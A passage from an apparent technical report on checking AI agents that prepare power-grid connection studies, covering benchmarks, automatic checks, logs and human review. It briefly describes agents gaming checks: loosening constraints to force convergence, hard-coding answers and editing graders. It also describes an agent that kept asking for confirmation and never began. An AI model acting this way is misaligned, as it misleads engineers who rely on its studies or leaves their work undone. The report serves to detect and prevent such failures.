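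| Opus 4.8 | 9, then 30 of 30 | 24, then 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27, then 30 of 30 | 29, then 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0, then 15 of 16 | 11, then 7 of 16 |

Three of the models solved fewer valid problems with the new format. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve and did slightly worse overall. A usage limit cut the Sonnet 5 test short.

The retest also showed how unstable such scores can be. With the old format and the same prompt, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the new one. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the results normally vary that much. A utility would have to repeat a test like this regularly, and use its own agent and solver, because none of the models tested here could run a solver.

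### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

If the agent refuses to continue without the impedance of the factory's transformer, the study waits until someone finds the data sheet. If it guesses, the guess goes into the network model, where it looks just like a manufacturer's value, so nobody has a reason to check it.

A user is more likely to notice the effects of a missing goal than those of a missing restriction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed information from the instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a directory. When the goal was missing, agents completed the task in only 13.8% of runs, so a user would soon notice. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain data, they completed it in 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions. But only 4.7% of the runs respected the restriction, and none of those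 completed the task. Agents can hardly obey a rule they haven't been given, but their output looks normal without it. For example, a planning department might have an unwritten rule that a certain line stays below 90% of its rating, and a report from an agent that didn't know the rule would still look complete.

Agents can also ask too often. When Shamseldein ran Grid-Mind with GPT-4o on eight complete requests, it kept asking for confirmation and never started an assessment. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions these agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement that the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned one that the user had left out. The answers could also be wrong. When one agent asked which year was meant, all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. Similarly, a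 developer who has not yet ordered a transformer may guess its impedance when asked.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, penalize both faults in one score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions, with 8% precision and 80% recall, scores 14.5% on the harmonic mean of the two.

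The test has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, resolving 61% of the gaps, with 54% of its questions on target.

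Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task but not explore the database. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so checking an application once, when it arrives, is not enough. For example, the agent may not discover that the inverter model lacks a trip setting until it sets up the dynamic study.

### Rules that force a stop

Ordinary software can enforce a stop more reliably than a written instruction. Grid-Mind, for example, checks each request for missing inputs and asks for the bus, the megawatts or the connection type if one is absent. On 15 incomplete requests, Shamseldein found that a stricter version of this check raised the share of correct responses from 13.3% to 100%. Before the change, the agent sometimes assumed values and went ahead. The test is small and covers only three fields.

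Software can also check the order of an agent's steps. In *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026), an agent runs studies on local distribution grids. If it changes a load but skips the step that updates the network, the solver can report success on the old grid state. PowerDAG's supervisor, a fixed program, checks before every tool call that the necessary earlier steps have run. If they haven't, it blocks the call and reports the missing steps to the agent. The system completed 98.0% of 150 test requests correctly with GPT-5.5 and 92.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, which was 6 to 50 percentage points better than the alternatives. Part of the gain may come from the worked examples that PowerDAG selects for each request. The supervisor can detect a skipped update but not an update that uses the wrong impedance.

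Stopping for every blank field would be slow, and a declared assumption is sometimes enough. The agent records the value it used, where the value came from and which results depend on it. It can then test whether a different value would change the decision. In the factory example, the breakers are adequate if the transformer's impedance is at least 7.7%. A real transformer of this size could easily be below that, so the agent has to ask. If the breakers could interrupt 25 kA, any impedance above 2.8% would be enough, and the breaker check could go ahead with a declared assumption of 10%. The voltage study would need its own test, because a higher impedance makes the voltage drop larger.

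The person making the request should also state their assumptions. While building his benchmark, Trashchenkov found that every agent failed certain tasks in the same way because the task descriptions left out a convention. The agents recovered once he corrected the descriptions. His short-circuit task now states the power base, the voltage factors and the fault resistance.

Relaxed limits need the same treatment. When a grid model has no solution, the software in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* loosens the constraints in five fixed levels, starting with limits on voltage angles, then line ratings and minimum generation. The fourth level cuts demand to 70% of generating capacity, and the last removes nearly every remaining limit. This makes sense for repairing a model with imprecise data. But in a connection study, a solution at the second level can't show that the lines are adequate,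 because their ratings have been loosened, so the agent has to report the level next to the result.

When a solver fails to converge, there should be a limit on what the agent may try. It could reasonably restart the solver from a different initial guess, but if it can also change ratings, loads or tolerances, it may eventually get convergence by changing the problem it was asked to solve. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) warns that ignored solver warnings or an invalid operating point can invalidate a study even if every step ran.

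Grid-Mind is meant to pass the case to a person when the solver fails to converge, a required input is missing or a number in the reply can't be traced to a tool. Shamseldein gives no figures for how well this handover works. To be useful, a handover should include the original file, the solver's messages and a list of everything the agent tried. It should also set a status that stops the workflow software from issuing an approval, because a warning in the report's text would not stop it.

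## What automatic checks and records can establish

Software can test an agent's study before anyone relies on it, but each kind of test detects only certain mistakes. Take the factory's 11 MVA generator again. An agent that forgets to add it reports a fault current of 24.2 kA instead of 27.5 kA, and the 25 kA breakers appear adequate. Six common checks would treat this error as follows:

| Check | What it can detect | Result for the missing generator |
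|---|---|---|
| Format and units | Blank fields, text in place of a number, a missing unit | Pass: 24.2 kA is a valid entry |
| Convergence | A calculation that did not reach a solution | Pass: the calculation finishes normally |
| Physical limits | Power that does not balance, impossible voltages | Pass: a grid without the generator is physically possible |
| Recomputation in a second solver | Numerical errors, unsuitable solver settings | Pass, if the second solver reads the same file |
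| Comparison with the requested changes | Missing, extra or misplaced equipment | Fail, as it should |
| Replay of the agent's tool calls | A result that the recorded steps do not produce | Pass: the same steps give 24.2 kA again |

Only the comparison with the requested changes uses the engineer's request. The other five start from what the agent built.

### Format, units and convergence

A format check confirms that every required field holds the right kind of value. Trashchenkov's benchmark software counts an answer with blank values, or with text where a number belongs, as failed and lists the faulty fields. Without this check, a single malformed answer could crash a whole series of tests.

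Mistakes in units are harder to catch. *Grid-Orch* (2026) describes an agent for OpenDSS whose tools all return results in one fixed structure, with the unit written next to each number. This makes a later step less likely to read amperes as kiloamperes. But if the agent writes 0.0402 kA instead of 40.2 kA, the number is wrong even though the unit is valid. A range test would catch this, for example by rejecting any fault current below 1 kA at a large substation. It would not catch a transformer impedance on the wrong base, because 0.10 and 0.40 per unit are both ordinary values.

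A convergence check shows only that the solver found a solution for the grid in the file, which may not be the grid the engineer intended. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (Hedayati Pirouzan, 2026) describes a similar problem in electronics. A 5 V supply feeds two equal resistors in series, so the point between them is at 2.50 V. If the far end of the lower resistor is left unconnected, no current flows, the upper resistor drops no voltage, and the point rises to 5.00 V. The circuit simulator reported this voltage without an error or a warning. Similarly, an agent could add the battery's transformer to a network model and leave its switch open. The power flow would converge, and every line would show the same loading as before the battery was added.

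A structural check, which looks for loose terminals, finds the dangling resistor at once. Hedayati Pirouzan ran both tests on 150 circuits designed with GPT-4o-mini:

| | Simulator ran | Simulator failed or never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the structural check | 117 | 7 |
| Failed the structural check | 16 | 10 |

Of the 16 circuits that only the structural check rejected, 12 had exactly the requested components but one loose terminal. With a stronger model, there were no circuits that only this check rejected. The check also accepted circuits that the simulator could not solve, because it counted the connections at each point but did not test whether direct current had a path.

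The software sent structural faults back to the language model for repair. In a sample of 45 circuits, this raised the share that passed the structural check from 40% to 84%, but the share with the right components rose only from 67% to 71%. An agent that keeps editing a network model until its checks pass could likewise fix mostly what the checks test, so a utility should keep some checks hidden from the agent.

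The format check in this system also rejects unsupported components instead of replacing them. When the model's output included a relay, which the software did not support, the software reported an error. Substituting a switch would have produced a circuit that ran well but was not the one requested.

### Physical and behavioral checks

Rojas and colleagues propose that an agent should report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed explicit tests of convergence, feasibility and consistency. The most basic physical test is whether generation equals load plus losses. Wu and colleagues allow a gap of 0.5 MW or 0.5% of the load, whichever is larger, and reject voltages outside 0.5 to 1.5 per unit. GridMind's summary with the 373.6 MW gap would fail the balance test, since the allowance for that grid is only 21 MW.

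A plausible study of the wrong grid passes all such tests. The best measurement of this problem comes from factory simulations that agents built for Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira. Testing that each simulation built and ran without stalling caught none of the 30 silent errors. The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a simulation behaves, including whether parts appear or vanish and whether a worker is busy while the worker's station is stopped. Together, the eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid simulations.

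Even the count of 16 overstates how well the checks performed. Fifteen of these errors were the same mistake, an operator who worked through a break, and one check caught all of them. The sixteenth simulation used the wrong unit of time, and a queueing check flagged it for an unrelated reason. The researchers also wrote the checks after they had seen how the agents failed. When they planted 45 defects in correct simulations, the eight checks caught 11, while a comparison with a reference model caught 32. No check on the simulation alone could detect that an agent had doubled demand twice, because the simulation was still internally consistent.

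Grid engineers could write similar rules, but they would have to think of each one before the error occurs. One rule that would catch the missing generator is that adding a generator must raise the fault current at its busbar. If the study gives 24.2 kA both before and after, something is wrong.

### A second solver and a list of changes

A second solver can expose errors in the first solver's calculation, such as the false voltage collapse in the Texas study by Kemabonta and colleagues. A run in other software, or in the same software without the agent's shortcut, would have contradicted that result.

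If both solvers read the same network model, though, any mistakes in it affect both results. Someone has to check the model against the data sheets. For a fault current like the factory's, that may take only one line of arithmetic. Trashchenkov uses hand-derived answers this way to test three of his grading programs, including the one for three-phase faults.

How closely two results must agree also matters. When Wu and colleagues tightened PowerCodeBench's tolerance from 1% to 0.1%, they rejected about 40% of the matching answers that had come from the wrong analysis and fewer than 2% of the sound ones. A utility that has a trusted second value should therefore use a tight tolerance, although more than half of the wrong analyses that pass at 1% would still pass.

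A program saves the network model before and after the agent's work and lists every difference, so the engineer can compare the changes with the request. For the 100 MW battery, the list should contain the battery, its transformer and the connection to the right bus. A higher rating for a nearby line would be an unrequested change.

This check can miss an error in the starting file. If that file already contains the battery from an earlier study, the list of changes will still show one new battery, as requested, so the program also has to test the total at the substation. The expected list also needs an independent source. If the language model that edited the network also turns the request into the expected list, it can misread the request the same way both times, and the lists will match. An engineer could enter the expected list directly, or ordinary software could take it from the fields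 of the application form.

### Five checks on answers that matched

In their audit of 610 matching answers, Wu and colleagues also measured how well five automatic checks find a wrong analysis behind a right number:

| Check | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Network and changes | Records the structure of the network and each modification before the solver first runs |
| Solver | Traces which calculation ran and whether it converged |
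| Physical sanity | Tests the power balance, the voltages and whether the expected results exist |
| Result extraction | Compares how the program and the reference program read the printed number from the results |
| Origin of the number | Searches for an answer typed into the code, then alters the network to see whether the output changes |

In the last check, the software alters the loads on the grid to see whether the program's answer changes. A calculated answer normally changes, but one that the model typed into the program stays the same. The researchers exempted quantities that should not respond to the alteration.

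After they set aside 38 answers to defective questions, 572 remained. The engineers' final verdicts were:

| | Wrong analysis | Requested analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 129 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 259 |

The checks caught 129 of the 143 wrong programs (90%), a strong result because all 143 had already passed a numerical comparison. But only 43% of the flags were correct, and the checks flagged 40% of the sound programs. About 5% of the unflagged programs were wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that such checks can be used to choose which programs an expert reviews first, but should not be used to approve or reject them.

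A utility might not reach nine in ten, because at least two of the five checks rely on a reference program that already performs the requested study correctly, and no such program exists for a new connection request. Software can still test the power balance or look for an answer that was typed in rather than calculated. To check that the code performs the requested study, however, the software needs some other statement of the network, changes and calculation the engineer wanted.

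### An error shared by a grader and its reference solver

A checking program can contain the same error as the program it checks. Trashchenkov found an example in his own benchmark, in a task about locating a fault on a distribution line.

Suppose a line runs from a substation past points 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each point has an indicator that trips when fault current passes it. A fault between points 2 and 3 trips the indicators at points 1 and 2 but not the one at point 3, because the current does not get that far. Trashchenkov's grading program wrongly counted the far end of the faulty section as part of the current's path. With that error, trips at points 1 and 2 would place the fault between them, one section too close to the substation, and a repair crew sent there would find no fault.

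As a safeguard, the benchmark required a reference solver to solve each case and the grading program to accept its answer. But Trashchenkov had derived both from the same function. Both contained the same off-by-one error, so their results matched and every self-test passed.

The error surfaced when three agents, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, attempted a newly generated case. All three named the same section, and the grading program marked them wrong. Their answer fitted the indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints, while the program's answer contradicted the readings.

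A utility could easily repeat this design. If its agent and its checking software both use the same in-house routine to convert transformer impedances, the check will not catch a wrong base in that routine.

### When agreement between models is evidence

Trashchenkov looked for an error because the agents agreed, and the indicator readings then showed who was right. The three agents also failed in the same way on a storage-scheduling task, but he found that the task was sound and the agents were wrong. He treats a unanimous failure as a reason to inspect the task. This method depends on agents that seldom fail, so he recommends independent recomputation for harder tasks, where they often fail.

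The value of agreement depends on how often the models err and how far their errors overlap. Suppose two models review studies, and accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong ones. The share of wrong studies that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[ p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models accept only 0.5% of the wrong studies. If the weaker model shares every error of the better one, they both accept 5%. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

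A second model from another developer is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements. When they read the judgments from the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the judgments, the different-family share was higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The models' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. The models judged short statements without tools, so these rates are weak evidence about agents that can run a solver, but the formula applies to any two reviewers.

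Using more accurate models does not remove the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not solve the problem either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question on hard science and mathematics problems. In one set of science results, models gave highly consistent answers on 77% of entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

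Engineers can detect some model errors without an answer key by checking for contradictions. For example, an engineer can ask a model whether the breakers are adequate and, separately, whether they are inadequate. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't detect an error when the model's answers are consistent, such as when it wrongly answers yes to "adequate" and no to "inadequate".

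In the manufacturing study, agreement between the agent's results was useful in one case and useless in another. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found the crane error in the published welding workshop model because three agent-written programs gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per unit, while the published model gave 4.84. With only one program, a mistake by the agent would have been the more likely explanation for the difference. But in the task where demand had already doubled, all nine attempts gave the same wrong answer because all nine relied on the same ambiguous sentence.

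In a connection study, agreement between agents is stronger evidence when their inputs come from separate sources. One agent could take the transformer's impedance from the application form and another from the manufacturer's test report. If all the agents read the same form and it contained a typing error, agreement among even ten of them would not reveal it.

A utility might also ask a language model whether a known weakness of the solver affects a decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this in computer engineering, using simulators with a planted flaw. On half the problems, the flaw changed which design was best. GPT-6 Sol chose the best design on about 95% of the problems where the flaw didn't change the answer, but on only 37% of those where it did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well with the flawed simulator as with a sound one. The other models often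 failed to choose the best design even after identifying the flaw.

### How many errors remain

The effect of shared blind spots is easiest to see in numbers. The ones here are illustrative. Suppose a utility's agents prepare 1,000 studies, and 50 of them are wrong. An automatic check catches 90% of the wrong studies, or 45, and misses five. A human reviewer then catches 60% of those five, which leaves two. If the reviewer tends to miss the same things as the check and catches only 20% of the five, four remain. In general:

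remaining errors = N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

N is the number of studies, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrong studies that the check catches, and r is the share of the remaining wrong studies that the reviewer catches. Testing the reviewer on ordinary errors does not measure r, because the check has already removed many of those errors.

A small overlap between the wrong studies that the check misses and those that the reviewer misses can double the number that get past both. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of all wrong studies but only 20% of those that the check misses. The reviewer then misses 80% of the wrong studies that get past the check, instead of the 40% expected if there were no correlation. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives a correlation of 0.27 for this case, close to the average of 0.25 that they measured between the written answers of two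 language models.

False flags determine how much work the check creates. The next table holds the correct flags at 45 and varies the share of the 950 sound studies that the check wrongly flags. It assumes each flag takes 30 minutes to review.

| Sound studies flagged | False flags | All flags | Flags that are right | Time to review flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 64 | 70% | 32 hours |
| 10% | 95 | 140 | 32% | 70 hours |
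| 40% | 380 | 425 | 11% | 213 hours |

The false-alarm rate was about 10% for the manufacturing checks and about 40% for the PowerCodeBench checks. On PowerCodeBench, where a quarter of the answers were wrong, 43% of flags were correct. If only 5% of studies were wrong, about one in nine flags from the same check would be correct. So as the agent improves, a larger share of the flags its reviewers see will be false alarms.

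These totals assume that the reviewer recognizes every correct flag. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten of the 45 correct flags, four or five more bad studies go out, which at least doubles the remainder in either case. The five bad studies that the check missed are scattered among the unflagged studies, which number 575 in the last row of the table, so a reviewer who reads only the flagged studies will miss all five.

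### Records for rebuilding a study

Another engineer should be able to rebuild a disputed study from its records. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* divides the necessary material into evidence, modeling, execution and governance records. For the battery, they could include:

| Record | What to keep | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The page of the application or data sheet behind each value | A guess looks like a manufacturer's value |
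| Network model | The file before and after the agent's edits | Nobody can list the changes |
| Assumptions | Each assumed value, the reason for it and the results that depend on it | The study may answer a different question from the one posed |
| Versions | The solver, the language model, its instructions and any manual pages it received | A new run may differ for no visible reason |
| Tool calls | Every call and its result, including scripts and shell commands | The path from request to result is lost |
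| Solver logs | Settings, tolerances, warnings and the final mismatch | A loosened tolerance looks like normal convergence |
| Failed runs | Their inputs and error messages | One success may hide many failures |
| Human edits and approvals | Who changed or accepted what, when and why | Responsibility is unclear |

A good log lets software replay the recorded steps without the language model, which may choose different steps if given the same request again. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes such a log for agents that design mechanical parts. The log stores every tool call, who or what made it, its arguments and its outcome. It also stores a hash of the resulting specification, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they change. An engineer who replays the log can compare hashes to find the first step where the replay differs from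 the original.

An exact match may be impossible because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding. The mechanical-design system uses a fixed order for part of the calculation during replay. For a grid study, it would usually be enough for the voltages and currents to agree within a small stated tolerance.

The log should show what ran as well as what the agent requested. In the PowerCodeBench case where pandapower ignored the option for a DC power flow, the program's call specified "DC" but an AC calculation ran. Wu and colleagues' trace of the solver shows the difference. They also recommend logging the source, version and hash of all documentation the software adds to a prompt, because an outdated or tampered manual page could change the program the model writes.

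The agent must not be able to edit its own record. Trashchenkov keeps his grading programs out of the agents' reach because an agent can ignore a written instruction to leave them alone. For the same reason, the server that runs the solver should write the logs and check results, and the agent should only be able to read them. An agent with a command shell, like one of the two that Etingov and Biswas built for PSS/E, also needs a log of what it does in the shell.

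Failed runs belong in the record because they show how the agent reached the final result. An agent that tries six sets of solver options and reports the one that converged has made a choice that a reviewer should see. Trashchenkov repeats a run automatically only when the cause was external, such as a dropped connection, and records the number of attempts and the reasons. Repeating a run until an answer passed would make an agent look more reliable than it is. A utility could apply the same rule by automatically repeating a run after a license-server failure but not after a power flow that did not converge.

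A complete log may still be hard to read. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared two ways for an agent to model the same welding workshop. Using a set of modeling commands, the agent could leave a list of steps that an engineer can follow, whereas using ordinary Python it left about 1,000 lines of new code. But the Python runs took about 14 minutes and cost $2 each, compared with more than 100 minutes and $39 for runs with the commands. Part of the extra time was due to the slow editor that ran the simulations.

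Human edits are easy to leave out of the record because people often make them outside the agent's software. Suppose an engineer opens the finished network model, corrects the battery transformer's impedance and reruns only the short-circuit study. Replaying the agent's log would produce a model with the old impedance, and the hashes would differ with no record of why. The engineer has to log the new value, its source and the reason for the change. The power flow and contingency analysis also need to be rerun, since their results are still based on the old impedance.

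## What human review adds and where it fails

Some wrong studies will pass the automatic checks, and then only a person can stop them. For example, an agent that leaves out the factory's new generator reports a fault current of 24.2 kA instead of 27.5 kA. The errors a person can catch depend on whether they supervise the work, review the finished study or approve it for use.

| Activity | What the person has to see | What the person has to do | How the missing generator could come to light |
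|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising the work as it happens | The request, the agent's plan and each change to the network model | Follow the steps, question them and stop the agent if necessary | The agent starts the short-circuit study without having added a generator |
| Reviewing the finished study | The application, data sheets, network model, solver output and report | Test the results against sources other than the report | The network model does not match the application |
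| Approving the study for use | The reviewer's findings, the open questions and the cost of being wrong | Decide whether the utility may rely on the study | Only if the approver asks who checked the network model, and how |

The same engineer may do all three jobs, but a utility can easily leave out one of them. An approver who receives only a two-page summary sees a current of 24.2 kA, a limit of 25 kA and the word "adequate". The law sets a separate test for whether an engineer who seals such a study has supervised it closely enough.

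*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts human control by how often a person steps in. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. A planning manager who reads monthly statistics about the agent is over the loop and might not learn of the missing generator until after the factory had connected it.

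### The argument for a human reviewer

The usual argument for letting an agent prepare studies is that a person will check them before anyone builds anything. A wrong study can still pass if the reviewer lacks the time or competence to judge it, doesn't look at the parts that can be wrong, or isn't free to reject it.

A wrong study can also pass when all four are true. People sometimes accept a machine's suggestion even though they know enough to reject it, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

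#### Time

An agent speeds up preparing a study much more than checking it. Suppose two engineers each have 30 hours a week for reviews, and a thorough review takes six hours. They can review ten studies a week. If an agent lets the utility prepare 40 a week, they have an hour and a half for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

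People short of time may also ask another AI model to check the work. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they relied on AI. One student, stuck on a series of errors, said that because of time constraints, one of the first checks was to ask a different AI model. The models kept giving similar answers.

Giving reviewers more time helps only partly. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment of whether the percentage was above 25%. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate under pressure. The sample was too small to support more than descriptive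 statistics.

#### Competence

Training in AI use does not prevent automation bias. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

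*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians whose advice was altered in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the unaltered advice helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the three altered cases, where scores would have been about 28 points lower. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, but many of these physicians went wrong even though their AI training gave them good reason to be aware of that risk.

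Field experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions |
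|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for laypeople. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Human review worked much better in other trials. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), four senior and four junior pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 477 corrected a diagnosis that the pathologist had gotten wrong without it, and 32 were less accurate than the pathologist's reading without it. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and in 12 of these the pathologist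 adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result. That one-in-ten rate probably understates how susceptible the pathologists were to AI errors, because they would have misjudged some of the 120 cases anyway. Total harm was small mainly because the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also supports oversight. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the model's responses. A cardiologist overseeing the model caught most of these statements, and the two together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any false statements they missed.

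Part of the difference between these trials probably comes from how often the machine was wrong and how hard its errors were to check. The participants matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used paid online participants who gained nothing from checking carefully. This is encouraging for utilities, although the 44 physicians were also working in their own field.

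None of these experiments used power engineers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a tool that offers control-room staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines, but the paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often staff accept a bad plan. Unlike the physicians, who could not test a diagnosis on the spot, engineers can rerun a solver. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an AI more as its answers get harder to verify. So power engineers may be good at catching a wrong voltage but much worse at catching a wrong impedance, which they can verify only by finding the data sheet.

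#### Looking at the parts that can be wrong

Reviewers tend to focus on what the machine flags. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, following wrong advice, from errors of omission, missing a problem that the machine did not flag. If an agent's report lists three overloaded lines, a reviewer may check those three thoroughly and miss an overloaded transformer that the agent left out.

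*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a design that withholds uncertain answers from clinicians. The design reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more real problems. An engineer might likewise assume that a breaker is adequate because an agent said nothing about it.

Reviewers need to check the method as well as the numbers. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked the now outdated ChatGPT Codex 5.2 for 20 separate scripts to solve the same statistical problem. Three did not run. Of the other 17, five gave extremely inaccurate estimates, and the researchers traced such errors to subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data wrongly. In two scripts, the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations, which anyone would notice. In another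 it was about three, still very large but easier to miss in a long table. A reviewer who checked only that the scripts ran would have accepted all five of the inaccurate scripts.

A reviewer also needs both the agent's report and its full record. Yang and Wang found that a flaw noted in one may be missing from the other.

#### Freedom to reject

NEJM Clinician notes that the 44 physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and that about 70% of participants in both groups did. They were also free to reject its diagnosis, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores. Reviewers need the freedom to reject a model's output, but having that freedom does not ensure that they use it.

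A reviewer in a planning department who rejects a study has to explain the decision to a developer who has waited years, and the study goes back to the agent or to a colleague. Accepting it creates no extra work that day. A manager can reduce this pressure to accept by counting a justified rejection as completed work and by not setting a target for approvals. But reviewers can also reject too much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested ways to make people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts, measured unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors. Participants were generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on tasks without any, so they were more likely to miss an error than to flag one that wasn't there.

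A reviewer who rejects sound work can make the results worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomized medical trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. If a future agent is right more often than its reviewer, the reviewer improves safety mainly by supplying information the agent lacks, such as the manufacturer's test report or knowledge of what is actually installed in the substation.

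### Two engineers and an agent at GKN Aerospace

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested supervision with practicing engineers in a different field, at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts. The engineers used an agent built on Claude Code and the company's own tools to prepare the loads for a strength calculation on the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine.

The new load data came in a different file format from the previous delivery, used imperial instead of metric units, and had new names for two attachment points. The engine maker also wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04. An ordinary script would have stopped at the new file format, and the new names would have made a later calculation fail. But using the wrong units or omitting the factor of 1.04 would have produced wrong results without an error message.

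The first engineer, who already knew how to work with agents, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps, and checked the script and output files at the end. The second engineer, who had no such experience, asked the agent to work one step at a time, reading the inputs and processing a single load case, and inspected each result before going on. Both ended up with the same correct files.

The agent handled all four changes correctly, so neither engineer had an error to catch. The trial therefore shows that two styles of supervision are workable, but not which is safer. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list the small number of engineers as one limitation and call for a controlled comparison of work with and without the agent. The lead author works for GKN Aerospace.

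They also ran the agent ten more times on the same task, without an engineer, and it passed every time. Even a perfect record of this length leaves a lot of room for failure. After *k* passes in *k* runs, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/k)

For ten runs this gives 74%, so the agent might still fail about one run in four. Demonstrating a success rate of 90% takes 29 passes in a row, and 99% takes 299. These results would apply only to the task tested, and changing the model or instructions would mean starting again.

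### What junior engineers no longer learn

The engineers who review agents' work today learned their trade by building studies. Someone who has converted a hundred transformer impedances by hand will probably question an impedance of 0.10 per unit for a 25 MVA unit on a 100 MVA base, which someone who has only read finished reports may not do. The assumption that reviewers are competent could therefore hold now and fail in ten or fifteen years, when the present reviewers have retired.

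Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that staff at grid companies may lose the skills they would need if the AI were unavailable or made a risky decision that they had to recognize. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues distinguish skill with file formats and software, which an agent can take over, from the judgment of whether a result makes physical sense. They see the main danger as companies no longer setting aside resources to develop that judgment. They add that supervising agents all day can be exhausting, as some software engineers have already found.

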